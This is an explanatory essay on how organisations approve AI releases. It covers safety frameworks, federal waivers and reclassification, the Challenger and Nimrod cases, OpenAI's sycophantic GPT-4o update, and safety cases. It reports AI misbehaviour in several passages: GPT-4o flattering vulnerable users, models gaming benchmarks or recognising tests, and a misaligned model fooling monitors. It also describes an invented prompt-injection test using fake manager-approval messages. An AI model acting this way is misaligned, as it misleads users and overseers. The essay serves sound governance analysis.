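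Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. Version 3.1 states that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, but the statement does not require it to. Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer. The evaluation group METR also published a review of one report in October. Both partly address the complaint that Anthropic evaluates its own work. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, and version 3.4 followed in July.

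Anthropic did not fully comply with the older, stricter policy either. In a 2024 review of the policy's first year, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. It judged that these lapses created minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. The change may have been sensible, but it shows how easily a company can change a requirement it has missed when no one else enforces it.

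### Google DeepMind, xAI and the EU code

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also starts from capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version, a model that reaches one needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model is safe enough. A governance body inside the company must find that argument adequate before general release. The company again judges whether its own model is safe enough, although its staff must set out their reasoning.

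xAI, the developer of the Grok models, chose numbers. Its framework of August 2025 allows deployment if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons. Another limit is that the model must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Anyone with the results can check whether xAI met these marks, which isn't possible with "sufficiently minimize".

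A precise threshold can still be too lenient. A model that lied 49% of the time would pass xAI's second test. A model that answered 4% of restricted queries would pass the first, but someone who tried 20 different versions of a forbidden request would have a 56% chance of getting at least one answer if the attempts were independent. OpenAI's advisory group can take account of such problems because it looks at all the safeguards together. The best arrangement would probably combine a published minimum score with a judgment that can only make the decision stricter.

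The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter applies to models that pose "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Before placing such a model on the market, a company that has signed the code must identify and analyse the model's systemic risks, apply safeguards, and determine that the remaining risks are acceptable by criteria it has already set. It must also report its reasoning and evidence to the EU's AI Office, but it does not need the office's approval to release the model.

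The code has more influence over which risks a company must consider than over how much risk it may accept. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because it didn't think persuasion risks fit its definition of severe harm. But the code requires companies to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, so OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for manipulation, as well as for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

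## Waivers, pilots and reclassification

OpenAI argued that the disputed safeguards had never applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, rather than waiving them. A required item can stop applying to a system in several ways without anyone meeting it, and most are harder to notice than a waiver.

Suppose the retailer's assistant has again failed the test against malicious instructions, with 6 successful attacks where the checklist allows 2. The retailer could still launch it on Monday in any of these ways:

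- The director of operations signs a waiver.
- The team calls the launch a pilot, and pilots are exempt from the test.
- A manager moves the assistant to a lower risk tier, which doesn't require the test.
- The team reads the trigger narrowly and decides that the assistant only requests refunds, so it doesn't count as a system that pays out money.
- The managers postpone the deadline for passing the test until January.

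Customers get the same assistant in every case, but an auditor would find different records. The waiver shows who accepted the risk and why, while the narrow reading may leave no record because the test formally never applied.

The best public evidence on these routes comes from US federal agencies, which have to publish inventories of the AI they use.

### What M-25-21 requires

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the current rules in April 2025 in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum and kept most of its safeguards.

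The requirements apply to "high-impact" uses of AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety, or on certain other interests such as critical infrastructure. M-25-21 also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including identifying criminal suspects, diagnosing patients and screening job applicants.

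An agency with a high-impact use must follow seven minimum practices:

- Test the AI before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks.
- Complete an impact assessment, which includes a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI and the signature of the person accepting the risk.
- Monitor the AI for poor performance and harm.
- Train the people who operate it.
- Keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
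- Give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
- Let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate.

None of these practices has a numerical pass mark. An agency must test the AI, for example, but the official who accepts the risk decides whether the result is good enough. The rule about non-compliance is stricter. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place, and had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply.

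Only an agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver, and the officer must first consult other relevant officials and may not delegate the decision. Each waiver exempts a specific application from one or more practices. The officer must explain in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in its context, why following the practice would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must certify every year that the waiver is still valid and reassess it if conditions change significantly, and can revoke it at any time.

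Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer has certified them and they are limited in scale and duration, but the agency must still apply the practices "where practicable". Where possible, people must be able to choose whether to take part in a pilot.

An agency can also decide that a use in one of the 15 categories does not meet the definition of high-impact. The government's inventories list these uses as "presumed high-impact but determined not". The table shows what record each route leaves under M-25-21 and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025).

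| Route | What the agency must record | What the public should see |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver | Written reasons, and a report to OMB within 30 days | A summary and justification |
| Pilot | The chief AI officer's certification | An inventory entry marked as a pilot, which need not describe the safeguards |
| Lower risk tier | A written notice to the chief AI officer, which OMB can request | A summary and justification |
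| Narrower reading of the trigger | Nothing extra, if officials think the use was never in a presumed category | An entry marked "not high-impact" |
| Postponed deadline | M-25-21 has no procedure for individual extensions | Nothing |

A lower tier is much easier to get than a waiver. Any "appropriate agency official" can make the determination, which does not expire and removes all seven practices at once. This is partly reasonable, because a waiver is permission to skip a rule that applies, while a determination is supposed to be a finding that the rule doesn't apply, and a true finding needs no renewal. But an official who would struggle to justify a waiver has an incentive to make a determination instead.

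Extensions mattered more under the earlier memorandum. In *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), OMB told agencies to report them along with waivers and determinations. OMB granted year-long extensions for 206 uses, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*. Agencies had cited difficulties with independent evaluations and impact assessments, among other things. The original deadline was December 2024, so M-25-21 in effect gave every agency another 16 months, including those that had never asked for an extension.

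### What happened at the deadline

FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done by 3 April. It published the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

The Department of Veterans Affairs did the most visible work. It filled in the nine risk management fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them. If staff stopped using those four, the department did what the rule required.

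| Agency | What it reported in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Fields completed for 90 deployed uses; four moved back or retired |
| Energy | Two uses reclassified as not high-impact; one waiver |
| Environmental Protection Agency | One use reclassified; its one deployed high-impact use had not met every requirement |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but listed the independent review as incomplete |
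| State | One high-impact pilot retired; no information on appeals for the two remaining uses |
| Labor | One high-impact use, with all the practices in place |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | No updated inventory |

The Department of Energy waived independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it lists the tool as not high-impact, so the requirement shouldn't have applied. The department may have granted the waiver before reclassifying the tool, or someone may have filled in the form incorrectly.

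Few other agencies reported any waivers. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, the government's combined inventory listed 110 uses that were presumed high-impact but determined not to be. GovExec (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses in the same inventory. So for every four uses that agencies accepted as high-impact, they determined that about one other presumed high-impact use was not, and they granted almost no waivers. Some of the 110 determinations are surely right, but the pattern is what one would expect if officials choose the route that takes the least effort.

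### When a lower tier is a correction

Some systems belong in a lower tier, and keeping them in a higher one wastes effort and delays useful tools. One of the two uses that the Department of Energy reclassified was Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Such office assistants mostly draft and summarise text, which OMB's reporting guidance treats as so routine that agencies may report these uses collectively. The other was Copilot Studio, which lets staff build their own agents, so whether it is high-impact depends on what they build.

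The refugee office at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) receives hundreds of forms a day reporting concerns about the safety of children it has released from its care. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* reports that the office's 2024 inventory listed an AI tool that would review these forms and recommend which to deal with first. A similar entry for 2025 mentions only extracting data and checking that the forms are complete, and HHS determined that this use was not high-impact. That may be right if the tool no longer ranks the forms, because its effect on children is then smaller. But if only the description has changed, HHS has avoided the safeguards. It is not clear from the public entry which is true.

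Another HHS tool, not yet deployed, would do the "first cut at scoring" essays from applicants for nursing scholarships. HHS did not list it as presumed high-impact, though an applicant with a low first score might reasonably think the AI had affected the outcome.

Most disputes of this kind are about the words "a principal basis". The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) argues that its border towers, which use AI to detect people, are not high-impact because the AI only alerts agents. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go. Froude has the better argument, because agents can check the alerts they receive but not the places where the system sent none.

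M-25-21 says that a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. The clearest guidance on what a reviewer would have to do is in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), from the government's personnel office. It advises agencies to ask what in fact justifies each decision. For example, an AI summary of a job application generally isn't a principal basis for the decision if an official reads the original application and records reasons based on it. If officials just sign off on the AI's output, the summary is a principal basis.

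This makes the lower tier depend on how people work after release. An agency may have enough reviewers when it makes the determination and too few a year later. An IT official at the Department of Agriculture describes that pressure in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026). A determination that relies on human review should therefore lapse if the review stops. Kupor's model wording does this by requiring officials to revisit the determination if an audit shows that the review isn't working as documented.

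When an agency reclassifies a system, outsiders can look at what else changed to help judge whether the move was a correction or a way to avoid requirements. A correction usually follows a change to the system, new evidence about it, or an error that the agency can identify. It should also hold up under a simple check, such as counting how often reviewers disagree with the AI. Avoidance is more likely if nothing has changed except that a deadline is close. Outsiders can also check whether the agency ever moves systems into stricter categories, since correcting mistakes honestly should sometimes have that result.

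### Homeland Security's later changes

DHS posted its update in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that in January, DHS had listed 51 active uses as high-impact and 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. One of the 51 was Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration agents use to identify people from their faces and fingerprints. Agents had been using it since May 2025, although Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had not finished the impact assessment or set up an appeal process.

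FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes several kinds of change in the July version of the DHS inventory. DHS lowered the tier of a visa database, explaining that it only served as an advanced search function. It also lowered the tier of an identity tool for travellers, but gave no reason and deleted its previously published answers about safeguards. ICE moved a licence-plate reader back to "pilot" after listing it as operational since September 2025, and erased its safeguard fields too. DHS raised one system, an airport security screening tool, to high-impact.

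Moving a live system back to a pilot can be legitimate if the agency also reduces its use, for example from the whole country to one office. Changing only the label should not count, but M-25-21 makes this possible because it sets no maximum length or size for a pilot.

Deleting an old answer is worse than leaving an answer blank, because it removes the evidence needed to judge the change. People found the deletions by comparing two versions of a spreadsheet. With very little work, agencies could keep the old entry and add the date and reason for each change.

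Audits so far have checked whether the information is present more than whether it is accurate. *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found in February that DHS's January inventory contained the required information. That review came before the July deletions. In October, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued that DHS and ICE had not met even the administration's own minimal standards of transparency.

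An agency can also leave a system off its inventory, and then it needs no waiver or determination. ICE was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, but the public inventory listed 23, according to records that Lawfare describes. Some of the omissions may have been lawful, since agencies can withhold certain uses. FedScoop reports that the GAO found that the Small Business Administration had published no inventory until this spring, though it had used AI since at least 2021.

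### Flying with a broken part

Airlines have a well-tested way to excuse required items. An airliner has thousands of parts, and some are usually out of order. A minimum equipment list sets out which parts may be broken at takeoff, how long they may stay broken, and what the crew must do to compensate. For example, if one of two air-conditioning units is broken, the crew may have to fly at a lower altitude.

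In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a master list for each type of aircraft, showing which parts can be out of order during a flight. Each airline bases its own list on the master and can make it stricter but not looser. Any part that matters to airworthiness and isn't on the list has to work. The airline must repair most faults within 3, 10 or 120 days, depending on their category and not counting the day of discovery. Other faults have their own limits. Mechanics record the fault in the aircraft's log and usually put a label next to the affected control. The captain can refuse to take the aircraft even when the list permits the flight.

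The most useful feature is that engineers and regulators make these decisions in advance, without the pressure of a waiting flight, so a mechanic only has to look up the part. The retailer could likewise decide, before any launch, which of its eight items can be waived. It might waive a failed test against malicious instructions for up to 14 days if the refund cap is lower in the meantime, but never allow a launch without a refund cap or an on-call owner.

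When a time limit runs out, the aircraft stays on the ground unless somebody acts. The M-25-21 memorandum requires federal chief AI officers to certify their waivers each year, but it doesn't state that a waiver ends if they don't.

The comparison with aircraft is weaker for failed AI tests. Engineers know what a broken air-conditioning unit does to an aircraft, and they have decades of data on how often the second unit fails, but a failed AI test is often a sign of a problem that nobody yet understands. The 6 attacks that worked against the retailer's assistant may be the only ones or the first of thousands. An organisation should therefore be less willing to waive a failed test than a missing document or a safeguard with a known backup.

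### The waivers before Challenger

The space shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, with rubber O-rings to stop hot gas from escaping through the joints. On a flight in April 1985, gas burned through a main O-ring in a nozzle joint and damaged the backup ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, responded that summer by imposing a launch constraint. Before each later flight, someone had to resolve the problem or formally waive the constraint.

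Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row, and all six returned safely. On 28 January 1986, Challenger took off in colder weather than any earlier shuttle. O-rings in another of the booster's joints failed, and all seven people on board died. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the senior officials responsible for the launch had not known about the constraint or the six waivers.

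A named official made and recorded each of these waivers, but this gave little protection. The person who imposed the constraint could also lift it, and the people who made the final decision never saw the total number of waivers.

The safe flights also made the next waiver easier to justify, although they were weak evidence of safety. If every flight had a 10% chance of disaster, six in a row would still return safely 53% of the time. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving one shot doesn't make the next one safer. The designers had not intended the O-rings to erode at all, so erosion was a sign that they didn't understand the joint.

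The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process "the normalisation of deviance" in a 1996 book on the accident. People see a result outside the expected range, study it and decide it is acceptable. The expected range then widens to include that result, and they judge the next one against the wider range. Vaughan argued that the engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's procedures for accepting risk and did not think they were breaking rules. If she is right, somebody needed to review all the waivers together against the original design, and more signatures on each waiver would not have been enough.

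### How easy a waiver should be

Even after Challenger, a deployment checklist should allow some waivers, because every checklist stops some sound systems by mistake and its writers couldn't foresee every case. A team that is sure its system has failed unfairly, but can't ask for an exception, will be tempted to call the launch a pilot or describe the system differently. The organisation then loses both the safeguard and accurate information about the launch. Similarly, if airlines had to cancel a flight for every broken reading light, crews would have a strong reason not to report broken lights.

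The federal figures fit this argument but don't prove it, since nobody knows how many agencies would have asked for a waiver if determinations had been harder to get.

But even a good official can do harm with waivers when the possible loss is large. In 1,000 launches, using the invented figures from earlier, the test against malicious instructions stops 60 weak assistants that no other item would catch and wrongly stops 45 sound ones. If the director waives 90% of the false blocks but is also persuaded to waive 10% of the real failures, the waivers save $1.62 million in delays and cause $3 million in losses. To break even, the director could waive no more than about 5% of the real failures.

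The result changes if each waiver comes with a temporary safeguard. If a lower refund cap reduces the loss from each mistaken waiver from $500,000 to $100,000, the mistaken waivers cost $600,000 in total, and the waivers as a whole are worth about $1 million. So it is usually more useful to ask what will limit the harm while the item is unmet than how confident the director is.

Agencies differ widely in how much they limit this power. The National Archives allows its chief AI officer to grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that the chief AI officer at DHS can now waive any requirement in a directive that took effect in September, including the bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that such a waiver has no expiry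 date and needs no independent review from the privacy or civil rights offices.

The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the two grounds in M-25-21 should still apply to the seven minimum practices. Those grounds offer less protection for the department's own bans, such as the one on improper large-scale surveillance. One official can lift such a ban indefinitely, which makes it weaker than most of the required items on the retailer's list.

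Getting a waiver should be easier than misleadingly labelling a system as a pilot or lower tier. The simplest way to achieve this is to make those labels harder to get, for example by requiring the same evidence, signature and publicity as for a waiver. The organisation should also count waivers for each item. If officials keep waiving the same item, either it blocks sound systems and needs rewriting, or people have become used to a fault. The count doesn't show which, so someone outside the launch team should find out.

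### A waiver for the refund assistant

This is a record that the retailer might write for Monday's launch. All the details are invented.

| Entry | What the retailer writes |
|---|---|
| Item | Test against malicious instructions: at most 2 of 200 messages may succeed |
| Result | 6 of 200 succeeded against version 1.4; logs attached |
| Reason | The repair needs ten more days, and customers now wait nine days for refunds |
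| What is known about the fault | All 6 messages claimed that a manager had approved the refund |
| Temporary safeguards | Refund cap cut from £100 to £20; total refunds limited to £2,000 a day |
| Largest possible loss from refunds | £28,000 over 14 days |
| Opinion of the item's owner | The head of payment security agrees, if both limits are in the payment system |
| Granted by | Director of operations |
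| Expiry | 14 days after launch, when the payment system stops accepting refunds from the assistant |
| Early end | Any day with more than five forbidden refunds |
| Renewal | Once, by the chief executive, after a new test |
| Earlier waivers of this item | One, in March, for a result of 4 in 200 |

The waiver expires automatically, so if everyone forgets about it, the assistant can still answer questions but can no longer pay refunds. The daily limit gives the director a figure to accept or reject, which is easier to judge than a statement that the risk is low. The limit covers only refunds, so a weakness that also exposed customers' addresses would need a separate decision.

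The last entry is there because of the Challenger disaster. The result was 4 in March and is 6 now. If the next team gets 7, it can point out that the retailer launched at 6 and lost almost nothing, and the pass mark of 2 will no longer stop a launch. The retailer could require someone outside the product teams to review the item before anyone grants a third waiver. The reviewer might find that the messages are unrealistically hard and openly raise the pass mark. Otherwise, the next assistant can't launch until it is repaired.

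A small pilot would also be reasonable. The retailer could offer the assistant to 200 customers a day for four weeks, tell them they can talk to a person instead, and keep the £20 cap. The written plan needs an end date and a maximum number of customers, because successful pilots tend to grow. If the retailer later opens the assistant to everyone, that is a launch, and the pass mark applies again.

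## Checklists compared with expert judgement

When the retailer's director signs a waiver, one person's judgement overrides one item on the list. An organisation could instead make a judgement-based release decision, in which a person or group looks at all the evidence and decides whether the system is fit for release. No single result settles the question in advance. The team would still test the refund assistant against malicious instructions, but the decision-makers would weigh 6 successful attacks out of 200 alongside the other evidence.

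### Impressions, votes and arguments

The simplest form of judgement is an expert's overall impression. The expert uses the assistant for a day and reports that it is ready, or that something is wrong with it. This is quick, and the expert may notice things nobody thought to measure. But experts often can't explain their impressions, so colleagues have to accept or reject them without being able to check them.

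A panel can vote instead. If five members are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 84% of the time. Members who have all read the same summary tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is smaller. A vote also gives every member equal weight, so if only the payment specialist understands how the refund system can fail, four colleagues who don't can outvote the specialist.

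The third form is a safety case, a written argument that the system is safe enough. It takes much more work than an impression or a vote, but other people can examine each step and say where they disagree.

Checklists involve judgement too, since somebody has to choose the items and pass marks. The two approaches differ most when a decision is due and the scores are good but an experienced person is still uneasy. OpenAI faced this situation in April 2025.

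### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which about 500 million people used each week. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning it excessively flattered and agreed with users. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the results users reported. In one, a person had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT told this person that it was proud of them.

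OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the update got through review. In one stage of training, OpenAI rates a model's responses using several reward signals, then adjusts the model to produce more like the highly rated ones. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. This signal and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

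The table shows the checks that OpenAI described and what they found.

| Check | What it covered | Could it stop a launch? | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users; also answers on subjects such as suicide | Yes | No failure reported |
| Evaluations of hallucination and deception | False statements and misleading behaviour | Mainly used to track progress | Not reported |
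| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Not stated | Generally good |
| A/B tests | A small number of users try the new version, and staff compare their reactions | Not stated | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing ("vibe checks") | Experienced staff talk with the model at length | Not by itself | Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off |

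None of these checks measured sycophancy, and nobody had told the hands-on testers to look for it. Some of the testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Yet OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to trust the good scores or the few experts who were uneasy. It launched the update because the users who had tried it responded well. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version for everyone, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call".

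This case is a good example for people who favour judgement. The testers gave the only warning before launch, and OpenAI treated it as advisory. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a post with the same title as OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) wrote that the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks.

But people who favour checklists can cite the same facts. No rule forced OpenAI to launch, so the final decision was also a judgement, and a bad one. The managers gave a lot of weight to A/B tests, which are a poor guide to sycophancy because people enjoy flattery. A more sycophantic model could easily have scored even better. A required test for sycophancy would probably have caught the problem without anyone having to trust a feeling, and Georgetown Law lists public datasets for such tests. The need for one wasn't hard to foresee, because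 OpenAI could have gone through its Model Spec and required a test for each kind of behaviour it rules out.

The case also doesn't show how reliable the testers are. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If some testers had felt that every update was slightly off, their unease in April was nearly worthless as a warning. OpenAI hasn't published what the testers thought of the other updates.

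### Did qualitative signals start to block launches?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, based on indirect measurements or "qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. Testers' impressions, which had been advisory, could now stop a release. OpenAI did not specify how many testers have to be uneasy, how uneasy they have to be, or who decides whether their concern is serious enough.

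There is little evidence about how the promise has worked. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them independently. OpenAI did keep the easier promise of adding a sycophancy test. The GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, included one, and GPT-5 did much better on it than GPT-4o had. By 2026, the company also had alignment tests that could block the internal use of Astra. But OpenAI does not appear to have named any launch that it stopped because of testers' impressions rather than test results. The public wouldn't normally hear about a launch that never happened, so the lack of a named example is weak evidence that the promise has failed.

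### The case for fixed requirements

One argument for fixed requirements is that they are consistent. A rule always gives the same answer for the same evidence, while an expert may be stricter on some days than others. Psychologists have studied for decades whether this consistency makes rules more accurate.

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, on questions such as which students would do well and which prisoners would reoffend. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the experts. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies from psychology and medicine. The formulas were clearly better in 63 studies, the experts in 8, and there was little difference in the other 65. On average, the formulas were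 about 10% more accurate. Their advantage remained when the experts were more experienced, and it was larger when the experts had information from an interview.

The interview result is a concern for anyone who relies on vibe checks, because talking to a model for an afternoon is similar to interviewing it. But applying this research to AI releases has several problems.

The formulas usually came from many past cases with known outcomes, whereas the retailer's limit of 2 successful attacks in 200 came from a meeting. But in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that formulas often beat experts even when they give every factor equal weight, so the exact numbers may not matter much. Choosing the right factors does matter, and OpenAI's list left out the most important one.

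A bigger problem is that the studies gave experts and formulas the same defined outcome to predict, so they didn't test whether clinicians could notice a new disease. People also have few chances to learn from their mistakes with new technology. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concluded that people develop trustworthy intuitions only in a fairly regular environment where they get enough practice and feedback. Someone who has judged the catastrophic risk of ten AI models has received almost no feedback on those judgements, and the person who set a pass mark for catastrophic risk hasn't received any on that decision either.

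So the research supports rules for familiar failures. If the retailer has records of thousands of refunds, it should use a tested formula rather than a manager's feeling to estimate how often the assistant pays the wrong amount. The research provides little evidence about who would first notice a new kind of failure.

Another premise is that fixed requirements resist deadline pressure, because a company can set them in advance, as airlines do with their minimum equipment lists. They also shift the burden of argument to the person who wants to launch, who has to justify a waiver if a required item fails. In April 2025 no required item had failed, so anyone who wanted to stop the update had to argue that a few colleagues' unease was reason enough to withhold a version with good scores.

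Even when a checklist requires a test, pressure can leave the team less time to run it properly. Georgetown Law cites a Financial Times report, published two weeks before the GPT-4o update, that OpenAI had substantially reduced the time and resources it gave to safety testing.

The last premise is that checklists improve accountability, because outsiders can check a published requirement against a result but can't check an expert's impression. Georgetown Law was still asking in July which metrics OpenAI had used for the update, what threshold applied and who had authorised the release. Published requirements would have shown at least the metrics and the threshold. But a list can also protect people from blame. A manager whose system passed every item can say that they followed the process, and nobody is clearly responsible for what the list left out. An organisation can reduce this problem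 by naming an official to approve the release as a whole, in addition to the owners of the individual items.

### The case for judgement

The main argument for judgement is that a checklist contains only the failures someone foresaw. Meehl, who did much to promote formulas, gave the standard example. If a formula predicts with 90% confidence that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, someone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction, because broken legs are too rare to be in the formula.

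People seem to find exceptions to a formula too often. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported that experts who are free to override a formula make more wrong corrections than right ones. This is a strong reason not to let a director release a system that failed its checks because the director feels it is safe. It is a weaker reason to stop experts from holding back a system that passed, because wrongly holding one back usually only delays its release.

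Supporters of judgement also argue that defects interact, but this is mainly a reason to repeat the required tests on the final version of a model. Ten small changes make 45 possible pairs, and no team will test every pair separately. A person who uses the finished model encounters all ten changes at once, which may be how OpenAI's testers noticed something, but an automated test of the finished model covers them all too. OpenAI did run automated tests on its combined update, and they missed the problem because none of them measured sycophancy. Interactions favour judgement only if they produce a kind of behaviour that no test measures.

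Finally, the systems keep changing, so a pass mark that was demanding for last year's model may be trivial for this year's. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether good scores on companies' alignment benchmarks reflect safer models or training that taught the models to game the benchmarks. An expert who suspects gaming can discount a score immediately, whereas a score that meets a fixed rule still counts until somebody rewrites the rule. Experts' knowledge also goes out of date. Someone who learned to test chatbots may not know what to look for in an agent that works alone for a day.

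Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements, and doesn't conclude that companies should rely on experts. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If this makes expert judgement unavoidable, the people making the judgement should at least show their evidence and reasoning, for example in a safety case.

### How a safety case works

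A safety case starts with a claim that is specific enough to be false. The retailer might claim that forbidden refunds will cost it at most £60,000 in the assistant's first 30 days. The team then divides this into smaller claims and gives evidence for each:

- The payment system rejects any refund that would take the day's total above £2,000. An engineer tried to exceed the limit and failed.
- The assistant has no other way to give customers money. A list of its permissions is attached.
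- Nobody can raise the limit without two signatures. The team attaches the access records.

If all three claims are true, the main claim follows, because 30 days at £2,000 is £60,000. A critic can now look for a gap. Suppose someone from customer service points out that the assistant can also issue gift vouchers. The second claim is then false, and the argument fails even though the assistant passed every item on the checklist. The team has to put vouchers under the same limit or make a weaker claim. (All these details are invented.)

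Real cases are far more complicated. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has eight main claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have an unknown, severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. The company supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which staff deliberately designed harmful training, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Another claim is that the company is somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if such a misalignment does exist.

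The second claim is a backup for the first. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the misalignment exists and a 60% chance that the safeguards would contain it. The remaining risk is 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%. But the 60% must be the chance of containing a model that has already fooled the tests, and such a model is probably better than most at fooling monitors too. If the chance of containing it is only 20%, the remaining risk is 4%. A critic can raise this point only because the company has written down both claims and how they fit together.

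Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as its models recognising tests more often than it believes. Arguments of this kind have mattered more at Anthropic since February, when the company gave up its implied promise to pause. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

### The Nimrod safety case

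On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister the government asked to investigate, explained in *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (2013) that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

The Nimrod's safety case concluded that the aircraft was safe. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) reports that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew it up with a team from the Ministry of Defence, and that QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* notes that it took four years, and Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* puts the consultants' fees at more than £3 million.

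Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors and missed the key dangers. If the people involved had done it properly, they would have found the fire risk and XV230 would not have been lost. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the Review's main explanation, that people widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Because they already believed the aircraft was safe, writing the safety case became a "tick-box" exercise.

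The Nimrod's safety case suffered from the same box-ticking that critics often warn checklists lead to, despite being far longer and more expensive. Long documents can make the problem worse because few people will read them closely enough to find the weak step. Human Factors 101 points out that, besides missing the fire risk, the safety case gave false reassurance and took resources away from managing safety.

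When BAE Systems presented its work as complete, it had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified". A crude checklist item that barred anyone from accepting a safety case with open hazards might have helped, and applying it would have required no expertise. It wouldn't have guaranteed a good analysis of the fire risk, since someone could have closed the entry carelessly, but someone would have had to sign their name to an answer.

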